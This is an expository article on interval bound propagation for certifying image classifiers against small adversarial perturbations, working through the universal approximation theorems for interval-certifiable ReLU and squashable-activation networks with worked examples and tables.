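# Universal approximation and its limits for neural networks certified by interval analysis

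## Interval bounds and the question they raised by 2019

Interval analysis, which machine-learning researchers also call interval bound propagation (IBP), computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output when its input may lie anywhere in a given range. Researchers use it mostly to prove that an image classifier keeps its prediction when every pixel may change by a small amount. The method takes little computation and its bounds are crude, yet by 2019 it had given some of the best proofs of this kind on standard image datasets. The networks with these proofs were much less accurate on unaltered images than networks trained without regard to proof. Nobody knew whether better training would close that gap, or whether intervals were too crude to certify any accurate network. Theorems from 2019 onward have answered parts of this question.

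The networks here are layered functions. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. The usual activation in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that a layer computes is called a neuron. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

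### Perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. If the input is an image, a person would not see the change. Because human perception is hard to describe mathematically, researchers use a distance instead. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel, and the l∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. A pixel of brightness r can therefore take any value in [r − ε, r + ε], so the ball is a box with equal sides. A network is robust at an input if its prediction is the same for every point in the ball.

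A failed attack proves little about whether a network is robust. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a handwritten eight and a small network that seemed robust. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, for 200 steps with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

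Certifying a prediction means proving that no such image exists. If t is the correct class, the proof has to show that the score of every other class j stays below the score of t at every point of the ball. The ball contains infinitely many points, so running the network on samples cannot prove this.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a perturbation that changes the prediction. Researchers build such verifiers on general-purpose solvers for logical constraints or for mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). In the worst case, the solver has to enumerate a huge number of cases. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*), so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Gowal and colleagues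 gave their solver ten minutes per test image before falling back on an approximation. For their largest network, which had 1.8 million hidden neurons, a complete solver was too slow, so they did not use one.

An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but does not always reach an answer. It computes bounds on the scores and certifies the prediction if the bounds are tight enough. Otherwise it returns "unknown", which may mean that an adversarial perturbation exists or only that the bounds were loose. The method is useful because it is sound. Its bounds contain every value the network can take on the box, so a certificate is never wrong.

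Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly across the whole perturbation box, so it cannot exceed standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on the proof method. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues trained a network whose certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 97.08% with interval bounds alone and 97.77% with their mixed-integer solver. The 0.69-point difference comes from images on which the network is robust but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it.

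Certified robustness is easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with accuracy. A network that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly robust and trivial to certify, but with a thousand equally common classes it is right only 0.1% of the time.

### The interval rules

Interval analysis replaces each number in the network's calculation by a lower and an upper bound. ReLU networks need only four rules:

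- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- λ · [a, b] = [λa, λb] for a constant λ ≥ 0
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

Multiplying an interval by a negative constant scales and negates it, which swaps its ends. For example, −3/2 times [0, 1/2] is [−3/4, 0]. The ReLU rule works because ReLU never decreases, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs.

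Interval analysis applies the rules layer by layer, starting from the input box. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias b, if the incoming box has centre μ and radius r (half the width in each coordinate), the outgoing box has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the full calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds can become too wide because positive and negative weights can cancel in the centre, while the radius adds their absolute values.

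n#(B) denotes the interval that the analysis returns for the box B, and n(B) denotes the set of values the network actually takes on B. Each rule returns an interval that contains every possible result of its operation, so n#(B) contains n(B). Shrinking the box never widens n#(B). When the box is a single point, the analysis returns exactly the network's output there, so it can overestimate n(B) only on boxes with some width.

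The standard example of that looseness is the function x − x. Its value is 0 everywhere. For x in [0, 1], however, the rules give

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

Each step is correct on its own. If x and y were unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, x − y could be anything from −1 to 1. The error comes from treating the two occurrences of x as unrelated. The same error occurs inside a network whenever two neurons depend on the same input. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a pair of neurons can only take the values (0, 1) and (3, −9). The smallest box containing both states is [0, 3] × [−9, 1], which also contains (1, 0). That state never occurs, but the next layer's bounds still have to allow for it.

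Some of the loss is easy to repair. Suppose a network's last hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1], the correct class has score h + 1/2 and a wrong class has score h. Bounded separately, the scores lie in [1/2, 3/2] and [0, 1]. These intervals overlap, so they give no certificate, even though the correct class leads by 1/2 at every input. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the comparison of scores into the last layer and bounding the difference h − (h + 1/2) directly, which simplifies to −1/2 before h is replaced by its interval. This does not work in earlier layers, where ReLUs separate the copies of a neuron's value and prevent them from cancelling.

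### What the classical approximation theorem leaves open

Does this looseness restrict what a certifiable network can compute? The natural place to look is the theory of which functions networks can represent, and its central result is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) and continuous functions on the unit cube. In the same year Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White showed that one hidden layer is enough even for Borel measurable functions, a class larger than the continuous ones. For a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set Γ, the theorem runs: for every δ > 0 there is a network n with

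|f(x) − n(x)| ≤ δ for all x in Γ.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) give the intuition for universal approximation in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. Each neuron can act as a step, and enough small steps added together can approximate any continuous curve as closely as desired.

Suppose a continuous classifier f keeps the correct class ahead by more than 2δ throughout a box. By universal approximation, some network has scores that all lie within δ of those of f. That network also keeps the correct class ahead on the box, and a complete verifier, which works with the network's true values, will eventually prove it. So with a complete verifier and unlimited computing time, universal approximation is enough to guarantee an accurate and provably robust network whenever an accurate and robust continuous classifier exists.

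This argument fails for interval analysis. The theorem constrains the value of n at each point, but the interval bounds depend on how the weights produce that value, so two networks can agree at every input and still have different bounds.

### One ramp, two networks

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, make the point with an example small enough to work by hand. Their function f is a descending ramp: it equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls as 1 − x between 0 and 1, and equals 0 for x ≥ 1. Two networks, n₁ and n₂, encode it. Both begin with a pair of identical neurons,

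h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x/2),

and both end by adding two neurons, y = g₁ + g₂. Only the weights in between differ. In n₁ they are

g₁ = ReLU(1/2 − 3/2·h₁ + 1/2·h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(1/2 + 1/2·h₁ − 3/2·h₂),

while in n₂ both neurons are

g₁ = g₂ = ReLU(1/2 − 1/2·h₁ − 1/2·h₂).

Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, we can write h for both. Each of these expressions then reduces to ReLU(1/2 − h), so in both networks y = 2·ReLU(1/2 − h). When x ≤ 0, h = 0 and so y = 1. When x is between 0 and 1, y = 1 − x, and when x > 1, y = 0. Both networks therefore equal f at every real number.

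Now send the box [0, 1] through both. The true range of f there is [0, 1].

| Quantity | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] |
| g₁ before the ReLU | 1/2 + [−3/4, 0] + [0, 1/4] = [−1/4, 3/4] | 1/2 + [−1/4, 0] + [−1/4, 0] = [0, 1/2] |
| g₁ after the ReLU | [0, 3/4] | [0, 1/2] |
| g₂ after the ReLU | [0, 3/4] | [0, 1/2] |
| y | [0, 3/2] | [0, 1] |

The bounds for n₂ are exact. For n₁, the upper bound is 1.5 times the network's maximum value, so the interval [0, 3/2] exceeds even the tolerance of 1/4 on each side that Baader and colleagues allow.

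The radius formula explains the difference. The weights −3/2 and 1/2 add up to −1, and so do −1/2 and −1/2, which is why the functions coincide. The absolute values add up to 2 in n₁ and to 1 in n₂, so the interval entering the ReLU is twice as wide in n₁. The value of g₁ could reach its upper bound of 3/4 only if h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/2 for the same input, which never happens. In n₂, h₁ and h₂ never fall and g₁ and g₂ never rise as x grows, so the endpoints of any input box produce the true extremes of the output.

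Suppose both networks are used as classifiers, where an output above 1/2 means class A and an output below 1/2 means class B. For the input x = 0.2 with ε = 0.2, the box is [0, 0.4] and the true outputs lie in [0.6, 1], so every point in the box is class A. Interval analysis gives [0.6, 1] for n₂, which certifies it. For n₁ it gives [0.4, 1.2], which extends below 1/2, so the verdict is "unknown". No attack in this box could succeed against either network, since they compute the same function. An interval certificate therefore depends on a network's weights as well as its function, and when one network fails to get a certificate, another network that computes the same function may succeed.

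### Failed training, or nothing to find?

Anyone can replace the ramp's bad weights with good ones, but an image classifier gets its weights from training. By 2018 researchers had begun to use the bounds during training. In this approach, called certified training, the optimiser lowers the error on the worst scores that the bounds allow, along with the ordinary error, and so favours weights that suit the method of proof. In a demonstration by Gowal and colleagues, a small network learned to separate 13 random points in a square. The interval bounds at its last layer were far larger than the true set of outputs at first, but tightened as training went on.

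Results on photographs were much poorer. Baader and colleagues gave 32.04% as the best certified accuracy reported on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small colour photographs, for ε = 8/255 (eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale). The standard accuracy was 49.49%, compared with over 95% for ordinary training. Other networks withstood known attacks on more than half of the images, but their robustness was not proven. According to the ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), certified training remained ineffective in all but the simplest settings.

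Figures like these could be explained in two ways. Good networks might exist that the optimiser was failing to find, or that needed more neurons than anyone had tried, in which case better training or larger models could help. Or there might be no good networks to find, because any weights accurate enough for photographs would also produce the kind of cancellation that makes the bounds of n₁ loose. Researchers would then need a tighter method of proof that needs more computation, since improving the optimiser would not help. Experiments could hardly distinguish the two explanations, because a failed search looks the same in both cases. Some researchers were also looking for properties of the datasets that might rule out any robust classifier.

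Baader and colleagues asked in 2019, "can certified training ever succeed or is there a fundamental limit?" They thought the evidence pointed towards a limit. They reduced the question to whether, for a given dataset and perturbation radius, any network exists that is accurate on the data and that interval analysis can certify. A proof could answer this without training a network.

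## 2019–2020: proof that certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function

At the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Baader and colleagues presented a proof that for every continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and also has interval bounds that are almost as tight as possible. The theorem is evidence against the limit that the low certified accuracies of 2019 had suggested.

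In full, let Γ be a compact (closed and bounded) set in m-dimensional space, and let f be a continuous function from Γ to the real numbers. For every δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B.

The network may depend on f and δ but not on B, so a single network has to give good bounds on every box in Γ. Wang and colleagues later called such a network a δ-interval approximation of f.

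When a box is a single point x, l and u both equal f(x) and interval analysis returns exactly n(x), so the right-hand inclusion becomes f(x) − δ ≤ n(x) ≤ f(x) + δ. The classical universal approximation theorem is therefore a special case of the new one.

The left-hand inclusion needs no separate proof. At the point of B where f is smallest, the network's value is at most l + δ, and this value lies in n#(B) by soundness. By the same argument, n#(B) contains a value of at least u − δ, so it contains everything between the two. (If u − l is less than 2δ, the interval on the left is empty and the inclusion is trivial.) All the difficulty is in the right-hand inclusion, which requires that the bounds extend beyond the true range of f by no more than δ.

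The interval n#(B) does not have to contain [l, u]. Soundness guarantees that n#(B) contains the network's values on B, but the network only approximates f. The upper bound of n#(B) can therefore be less than u, even though f reaches u on B.

The theorem extends easily to other cases. For a function with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores, Baader and colleagues apply it to each output separately. Perturbation sets for distances other than l∞ are not boxes, but boxes can cover them. The thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* notes that the result also holds for tighter methods of proof. If a sound method never returns wider bounds than interval analysis, its bounds lie between the network's true range and n#(B), which are both already within δ of the target.

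Researchers had proved related theorems for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, so if the constant is small and one class has a clear lead, the predicted class stays the same throughout a region around the input. Baader and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that networks with a sorting activation, GroupSort, can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1. Continuous functions are a larger set because they can be arbitrarily steep.

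### Why a fine grid is not enough

The textbook way to approximate a continuous function f is to lay a grid over its domain, put a small local function on each grid point, scale each one to the value of f there, and add them up. With a fine enough grid, the sum is close to f everywhere. Wang and colleagues explain that this fails for intervals because the input is a box, which can cover many grid cells at once.

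The simplest target is a constant function, such as f = 1 on [0, 1]. It can be written as a sum of eleven tent functions, one for each grid point 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Each tent equals 1 at its own point, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring points, and is 0 beyond them. The tents add up to exactly 1 at every x, so the sum has no approximation error. But on the box [0, 1], each tent takes every value from 0 to 1. Interval analysis does not account for the fact that the tents cannot all be high at the same x, so it returns [0, 11] even with exact bounds for each tent. Halving the grid spacing gives 21 tents and widens the result to [0, 21].

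Clipping the sum, so that every value above 1 becomes 1, reduces the interval from [0, 11] to [0, 1]. This corrects the upper bound, but the lower bound is still 0. Adding a wider local function that equals 1 on all of [0, 1] corrects the lower bound. Its interval on that box is [1, 1], and the other functions contribute [0, 11], so the sum is [1, 12], which clipping reduces to the exact result, [1, 1].

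Clipping works here because the function has a known ceiling. A function that varies has no single height at which to clip the sum, so Baader and colleagues cut f into thin horizontal layers, each with its own ceiling, and build a clipped sum for each layer.

### Slices and the grid

The slices work like the height bands on a contour map. Let ξ₀ be the minimum of f on its whole domain, and mark levels ξ₀, ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_N at equal distances up to the maximum. The distance between neighbouring levels is δ/2. (If a whole number of such steps does not fit, a slightly smaller δ will make it fit.) Slice k is the part of f between ξₖ and ξₖ₊₁:

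- fₖ(x) = 0 where f(x) ≤ ξₖ
- fₖ(x) = f(x) − ξₖ where f(x) lies between ξₖ and ξₖ₊₁
- fₖ(x) = δ/2 where f(x) ≥ ξₖ₊₁

At any x, the slices below f(x) are full, the slices above it are empty, and one slice may be partly full. Adding all the slices to ξ₀ gives f(x).

For each slice the proof needs a network sₖ whose output lies between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). The network does not have to follow the slice closely. It has to meet three conditions on every box B:

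- sₖ#(B) lies within [0, 1], whatever B is.
- sₖ#(B) = [1, 1] if f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ everywhere on B, so that f clears the slice by at least one full slice height.
- sₖ#(B) = [0, 0] if f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ everywhere on B, so that f stays at least one slice height below it.

Between these two cases, the network can output anything as long as its bounds stay within [0, 1]. This allows it to slope between its high and low regions, as a ReLU network must because it is continuous.

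The next step is to lay a grid with spacing 1/M in every coordinate, where M is a whole number large enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between any two points within l∞ distance 1/M of each other. Such an M exists because a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous (the Heine–Cantor theorem).

The building block is a bump, a small network that equals 1 on a chosen box with corners on the grid and 0 outside a slightly larger box. For slice k, we place a bump on the smallest grid box containing each box B on which f ≥ ξₖ₊₂. There are infinitely many such B, but the domain contains only finitely many grid boxes, so finitely many bumps suffice. Each B, however many cells it spans, lies inside a single grid box that has its own bump, which is the second repair from the tent example.

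The choice of M keeps these bumps away from regions where f is small. The smallest grid box around B extends less than 1/M beyond B in any direction, so f is still at least ξₖ₊₁ there. The bump falls to 0 within another 1/M, where f is still at least ξₖ. A box on which f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ therefore does not overlap any of the slice's bumps.

### Building a bump from ReLUs

In one dimension, a bump on [a, b] is the smaller of two ramps, with negative values replaced by 0. One ramp equals 1 to the right of a and falls as x moves left of a. The other equals 1 to the left of b and falls as x moves right of b. In m dimensions, there are two ramps per coordinate, one for each face of the box, and the bump is the smallest of all 2m ramps, again with negative values replaced by 0.

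A single ReLU clips a ramp at 1, because min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Interval analysis is exact on this formula, since x occurs in it only once. The minimum of two numbers takes four ReLUs:

min(x, y) = ½ · [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

The first two terms together equal x + y and the last two subtract |x − y|, which leaves twice the smaller number. For more than two numbers, the network takes the minimum of each pair, then pairs the results and repeats until one number remains.

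Interval analysis loses precision in the minimum network because x and y each occur four times in the formula. If both lie in [0, 1], the true minimum also lies in [0, 1], but interval analysis of the formula gives [−1, 1]. This error is harmless, since the ReLU at the end of the bump raises the lower bound to 0. An upper bound that is too high is more serious because it can make the bump look positive where it is 0.

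Suppose the grid has spacing 1 and the bump sits on the unit square, with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1. Let the input box be x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 2], which starts at the next grid line to the right. Try ramps with slope 1, just steep enough to reach 0 at that line. The intervals are then:

| Quantity | Slope 1 | Slope 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left ramp | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Right ramp | [−1, 0] | [−15, −7] |
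| Bottom ramp | [0, 1] | [−7, 1] |
| Top ramp | [0, 1] | [−7, 1] |
| Minimum of left and right | [−1, 0] | [−15, −7] |
| Minimum of bottom and top | [−1, 1] | [−15, 1] |
| Minimum of all four | [−5/2, 1/2] | [−27, −3] |
| Bump, after the final ReLU | [0, 1/2] | [0, 0] |

With slope 1, the bump is 0 on the whole input box, but interval analysis gives it an upper bound of 1/2. A sum of many such bumps could have a large upper bound where every bump is 0. With slope 8, the right ramp has fallen to −7 by the next grid line. Interval analysis still loses precision in the minimum network and gives an upper bound of −3 instead of −7, but the final ReLU turns this negative bound into 0.

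The general rule is simple. If one input to the minimum network is at most b and the other is at most 1, the upper bound of the result is at most (b + 1)/2. Each round can therefore halve the distance between the upper bound and 1. To stay at or below 0 after all the rounds, a ramp has to start far enough down, and Baader and colleagues make the slope M·ℓ with

ℓ = 2^(⌈log₂ 2m⌉ + 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At the next grid line a ramp has then fallen to 1 − ℓ, a distance of ℓ below 1. A tournament among 2m ramps has ⌈log₂ 2m⌉ rounds, so this is enough with a factor of two to spare. For m = 2 the formula gives ℓ = 8, the slope in the right-hand column.

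This leads to the precision lemma for bumps. On every input box, the interval of a bump lies within [0, 1]. It is exactly [1, 1] if the input box lies inside the bump's own grid box, because all the ramps equal 1 there. It is exactly [0, 0] if the input box lies entirely beyond the neighbouring grid lines. Disjoint boxes are separated in at least one coordinate, so in this case at least one ramp is at most 1 − ℓ on the whole input box, which is enough to bring the upper bound down to 0. For an input box that overlaps the bump's sloping edge, the lemma guarantees only that the interval lies within [0, 1].

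### Adding up the slices

The network for slice k adds its bumps and clips the sum at 1:

sₖ(x) = min(1, sum of the slice's bumps at x).

All three conditions follow. The bounds stay within [0, 1] because no bump has a negative lower bound and clipping caps the sum at 1. If f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on B, one bump sits on a grid box that contains B. That bump's interval is [1, 1] and the others can only add to it, so the clipped sum is [1, 1]. If f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on B, then B does not overlap any bump, so every bump's interval is [0, 0], and so is their sum.

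The complete network stacks the slices:

n(x) = ξ₀ + δ/2 · (s₀(x) + s₁(x) + … + s_N₋₁(x)).

Any number of slices in this last sum may have the interval [0, 1], but adding these intervals loses no precision. If f on the box B runs from well below slice k to well above it, then sₖ takes both values 0 and 1 on B, so [0, 1] is the correct interval. When this happens for many slices, they are all 0 where f is lowest on B and all 1 where f is highest, so their sum reaches both ends of the added intervals. Adding the tents' intervals gave a much looser bound because tents never peak at the same point.

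Errors can come only from slices near the ends of the true range. Let the minimum l of f on B lie in slice i, between ξᵢ and ξᵢ₊₁, and let the maximum u lie in slice j. Every slice up to i − 2 has the interval [1, 1] and every slice from j + 2 upwards has [0, 0]. The slices in between have bounds somewhere within [0, 1]. Adding up gives

n#(B) ⊆ [ξᵢ₋₁, ξⱼ₊₂].

Since l is at most ξᵢ₊₁, the lower end is at most two slice heights below l. Since u is at least ξⱼ, the upper end is at most two slice heights above u. Two slice heights equal δ, so the theorem follows.

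So slices i − 1 and i can make the lower bound too low, slices j and j + 1 can make the upper bound too high, and clipping limits the error from each slice to δ/2. The number of such slices does not depend on the size of the box, how many cells it covers, how many bumps the slices contain or how many inputs the network has. Without clipping, a single slice could contribute an error as large as its number of bumps. The clipping relies on the ceiling that slicing provides.

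### The cubic example

Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2]. The curve starts at 2, falls to −2 at x = −1, climbs back to 2 at x = 1 and ends at −2. Five slices of height 4/5 cover this range, with levels at −2, −6/5, −2/5, 2/5, 6/5 and 2. The slice height corresponds to δ = 8/5, which is very coarse.

The table follows two boxes through the network. The first, [−1, 1], comes from the paper. The result for the second, [0, 1/2], depends on the grid, and its entries assume a spacing of 1/11. This spacing is small enough because f changes by less than 0.77 over that distance, and the proof allows a change of 0.8.

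| Slice | From level | To level | Interval on [−1, 1] | Interval on [0, 1/2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6/5 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 1 | −6/5 | −2/5 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | −2/5 | 2/5 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 2/5 | 6/5 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| 4 | 6/5 | 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Bounds n# | | | [−2, 6/5] | [−6/5, 2/5] |
| True range of f | | | [−2, 2] | [0, 11/8] |

On [−1, 1], the top slice has no bumps because a bump there would require f to reach 14/5, which is 4/5 above the slice, and f never exceeds 2. Slice 3 has bumps at x = −2 and x = 1, the only two points where f reaches 2. Four slices each contribute the interval [0, 1], so the output interval is −2 + 4/5 · [0, 4] = [−2, 6/5]. This satisfies the theorem, which requires the output interval to contain [−2/5, 2/5] and lie within [−18/5, 18/5], although the upper bound is 4/5 below the maximum of f.

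In both columns, that discrepancy arises because the network is a crude staircase that runs below f, not because interval analysis is imprecise. On the first box, the network equals −2 at x = −1 and 6/5 at x = 1, so the bounds [−2, 6/5] are exactly its range. The bounds on the second box are also exact, since the network equals −6/5 at x = 0 and 2/5 at x = 1/2.

The second box also shows that a coarse δ can make the bounds loose. The function f is at least 0 on [0, 1/2], but the lower bound is −6/5, which is too low to prove that f stays above, say, −1. More slices and a finer grid would raise the bound to within any chosen distance of 0.

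### What follows for classifiers

Baader and colleagues apply the theorem to trained classifiers. A trained classifier n′ is a neural network and therefore a continuous function, so the theorem guarantees a second network n that is as accurate as n′. Interval analysis can certify this n as well as a complete verifier can certify n′.

Turning close bounds into certificates takes one more step, because separate bounds on two scores can overlap, as they did for h and h + 1/2 in the earlier example. It is safer to approximate each class's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. Leads are continuous functions of the input, and a class's lead is positive exactly where n′ predicts that class.

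Suppose a complete verifier proves that n′ predicts class t on a whole box. Then the lead of t has a minimum μ > 0 on the box, and every other class has a lead of at most −μ. If n approximates the leads with some δ < μ, its interval bounds on this box put the output for t at μ − δ or more, which is positive, and every other output at −μ + δ or less, which is negative. Interval analysis therefore certifies the box. If μ is 0.1, for example, δ = 0.05 is small enough.

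A test set contains finitely many images, so the boxes that the complete verifier certifies have a smallest μ. If δ is below that value and below the winning lead at each test image, the network n makes the same predictions as n′ on the test set (leaving aside exact ties) and has at least as many certificates. For an image outside the test set, if the lead comes within δ of zero somewhere in the surrounding box, interval analysis may fail on n even though a complete verifier would succeed on n′.

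Baader and colleagues conclude that if n′ exists and training does not produce a matching n, then either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) grant that the search for easily analysed networks "might not be futile", but think that existence theorems of this kind fail to explain the poor accuracy of provable training and even contradict it.

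The conclusion depends heavily on n′, because the second network copies the first one's robustness and adds none. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has many adversarial perturbations, and a faithful copy will have them too. The more interesting candidates are the networks that withstood known attacks on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. If those networks really are robust on that many images, then some other network has an interval-certified accuracy above 50%. Without a proof that they are, the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

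### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is constructive and describes the network bump by bump, but as Baader and colleagues say, it is not a training method. Training adjusts weights step by step using labelled examples, whereas the construction requires complete knowledge of f. Choosing the bumps for a slice requires knowing every grid box on which f stays above a given level. If f comes from a trained classifier, finding those boxes means solving a complete verifier's problem repeatedly, across the whole input space. The construction in effect stores the verifier's answers in the weights, with one bump for each grid box that passes. Nothing in the proof suggests that gradient-based training would arrive at weights like these, or at any others with equally good bounds.

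The theorem also gives no useful bound on network size. Uniform continuity guarantees that some grid spacing works but doesn't give its value, and Wang and colleagues point out that constructions of this kind grow exponentially with the input domain. Baader and colleagues attribute a failed search to a lack of capacity, but the network needed could be far too large for any computer to hold. They left the required size, and the difficulty of finding such networks with standard optimisers, to future work. Their proof covers only ReLU networks, a restriction that Wang and colleagues soon removed.

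Finally, δ has to be positive. As it shrinks, the construction needs more slices and a finer grid, so the networks keep growing and none has exact bounds. No other construction can always achieve exact bounds either, because even some convex piecewise linear functions of a single variable have no ReLU network with precise interval bounds, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. A classifier can tolerate a positive δ as long as the boxes around differently labelled points stay apart, because f can then favour the correct label by a clear margin on all of them. If the boxes grow until they almost touch, the margin between labels for a continuous f has to change sign across an ever narrower gap. Mirman and colleagues found that three labelled points on a line are enough to rule out a network that interval analysis can certify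 on every such box.

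## 2020–2022: other activation functions and the number of neurons required

The 2020 theorem covered only ReLU networks and left open how many neurons they need. Wang and colleagues then proved the interval universal approximation theorem, which gives the same guarantee for networks with any squashable activation, a class that includes most activations used in practice. They posted the paper the same year and published it in 2022 at POPL, a programming languages conference. Their proof uses the same slices and grid but builds the bumps differently, with fewer neurons.

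### Squashable activations

An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different finite values, one far to the left and one far to the right. The sigmoid, for example, levels off at 0 and 1. An activation is also squashable if one can build a function with these properties using sums, constants and copies of the activation. This second condition covers ReLU, which grows without limit.

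For ReLU, two copies are enough. Take t(1 − t(−x)) with t = ReLU:

- For x ≤ −1, the inner ReLU returns −x, which is at least 1. The outer ReLU receives 1 + x, which is at most 0, and returns 0.
- For x between −1 and 0, the result is 1 + x.
- For x ≥ 0, the inner ReLU returns 0 and the outer one returns 1.

The result is a ramp of width 1 between two flat stretches. Interval analysis is exact on it because x occurs only once. The same formula works for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, where the limits are 0 and log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. It also works for ELU, which curves down to −1 on the left instead of staying at 0. The limits are then −1 and 2, and scaling and shifting the output changes them to 0 and 1. From here on, t stands for the resulting function, with limits 0 and 1.

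Networks with polynomial activations can't provide δ-interval approximations of all continuous functions. Every δ-interval approximation is also an ordinary approximation, and Wang and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken that networks with polynomial activations are not universal approximators in the ordinary sense.

### Stretching a curve into a step

Multiplying the input of t by a large number squeezes its rise into a short distance, so that it resembles a step. Since t approaches 0 on the left and 1 on the right, for any small tolerance θ > 0 there is a distance D such that t(x) < θ for x ≤ −D and t(x) > 1 − θ for x ≥ D. On a grid with spacing 1/M, the factor μ = 2DM makes t(μx) rise from below θ to above 1 − θ within one spacing. For the sigmoid with θ = 0.01, D is about 4.6, so a grid spacing of 0.1 gives μ ≈ 92.

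Subtracting two steps gives a test for whether a coordinate x lies in an interval [a, b] of the grid:

p(x) = t(μ(x − a + 1/(2M))) − t(μ(x − b − 1/(2M))).

The first step rises just before a and the second just after b. Their difference is close to 1 on [a, b] and close to 0 at and beyond the neighbouring grid lines.

In m dimensions, the 2020 bump took the minimum of 2m ramps, and interval analysis lost precision in every round of that tournament. Wang and colleagues add up the m tests instead. If every coordinate passes, the sum is close to m. If one coordinate fails, the sum is at most about m − 1. One more stretched copy of t separates the two cases:

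bump(x) = t(μ(p₁(x₁) + … + p_m(x_m) − m(1 − 2θ) + 1/(2M))).

The addition itself costs no precision, because each test depends on a different coordinate and the coordinates of a box vary independently.

The previous section's example shows the difference. Its bump sits on the unit square, the grid spacing is 1, and the input box is x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 2]. The ReLU version of t reaches 0 and 1 exactly, so θ = 0, D = 1 and μ = 2.

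| Quantity | x₁ in [2, 3] | x₂ in [−1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Step just before 0 | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Step just after 1 | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Test p (difference of the steps) | [0, 0] | [−1, 1] |

The intervals for the tests add up to [−1, 1]. Subtracting 2, adding 1/2 and doubling gives [−5, −1], which t maps to the exact answer, [0, 0]. The interval for the test on x₂ is wider than the true range, [0, 1], but only its lower bound is wrong, and the last step removes the error. The 2020 bump needed ramps with slope 8 to get the same result, and its slopes grow with m, whereas with ReLUs the factor μ = 2M is enough in every dimension.

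### Why the slices shrink to δ/3

A slice network adds up its bumps, subtracts 1/2 and applies a stretched t once more. In the 2020 proof, slices well below f contribute exactly 1 and slices well above it contribute exactly 0. A sigmoid never reaches either value, so the contributions are only above 1 − θ or below θ. Each gap is tiny, but every slice can have one.

Wang and colleagues choose θ so small that these gaps add up to at most one slice height. The slices near the ends of the true range could already move each bound by up to two slice heights. Each bound can now move by up to three, so each slice can be at most δ/3 high instead of δ/2.

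The tolerance also has to stay below 1/4 divided by the number of grid boxes, because a slice adds the outputs of all its bumps, and many outputs just above 0 could otherwise add up to a value mistaken for 1. The tolerance affects the size of the weights. With 4,356 grid boxes, the sigmoid needs D ≈ 9.8. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is also squashable but approaches its limits much more slowly, so it needs D ≈ 8,700 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1.

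ReLU networks do not need the thinner slices that the general proof uses for every activation. ReLU's version of t reaches its limits exactly, so there are no gaps and a slice height of δ/2 is still enough. Avoiding thinner slices also avoids the finer grid they would require.

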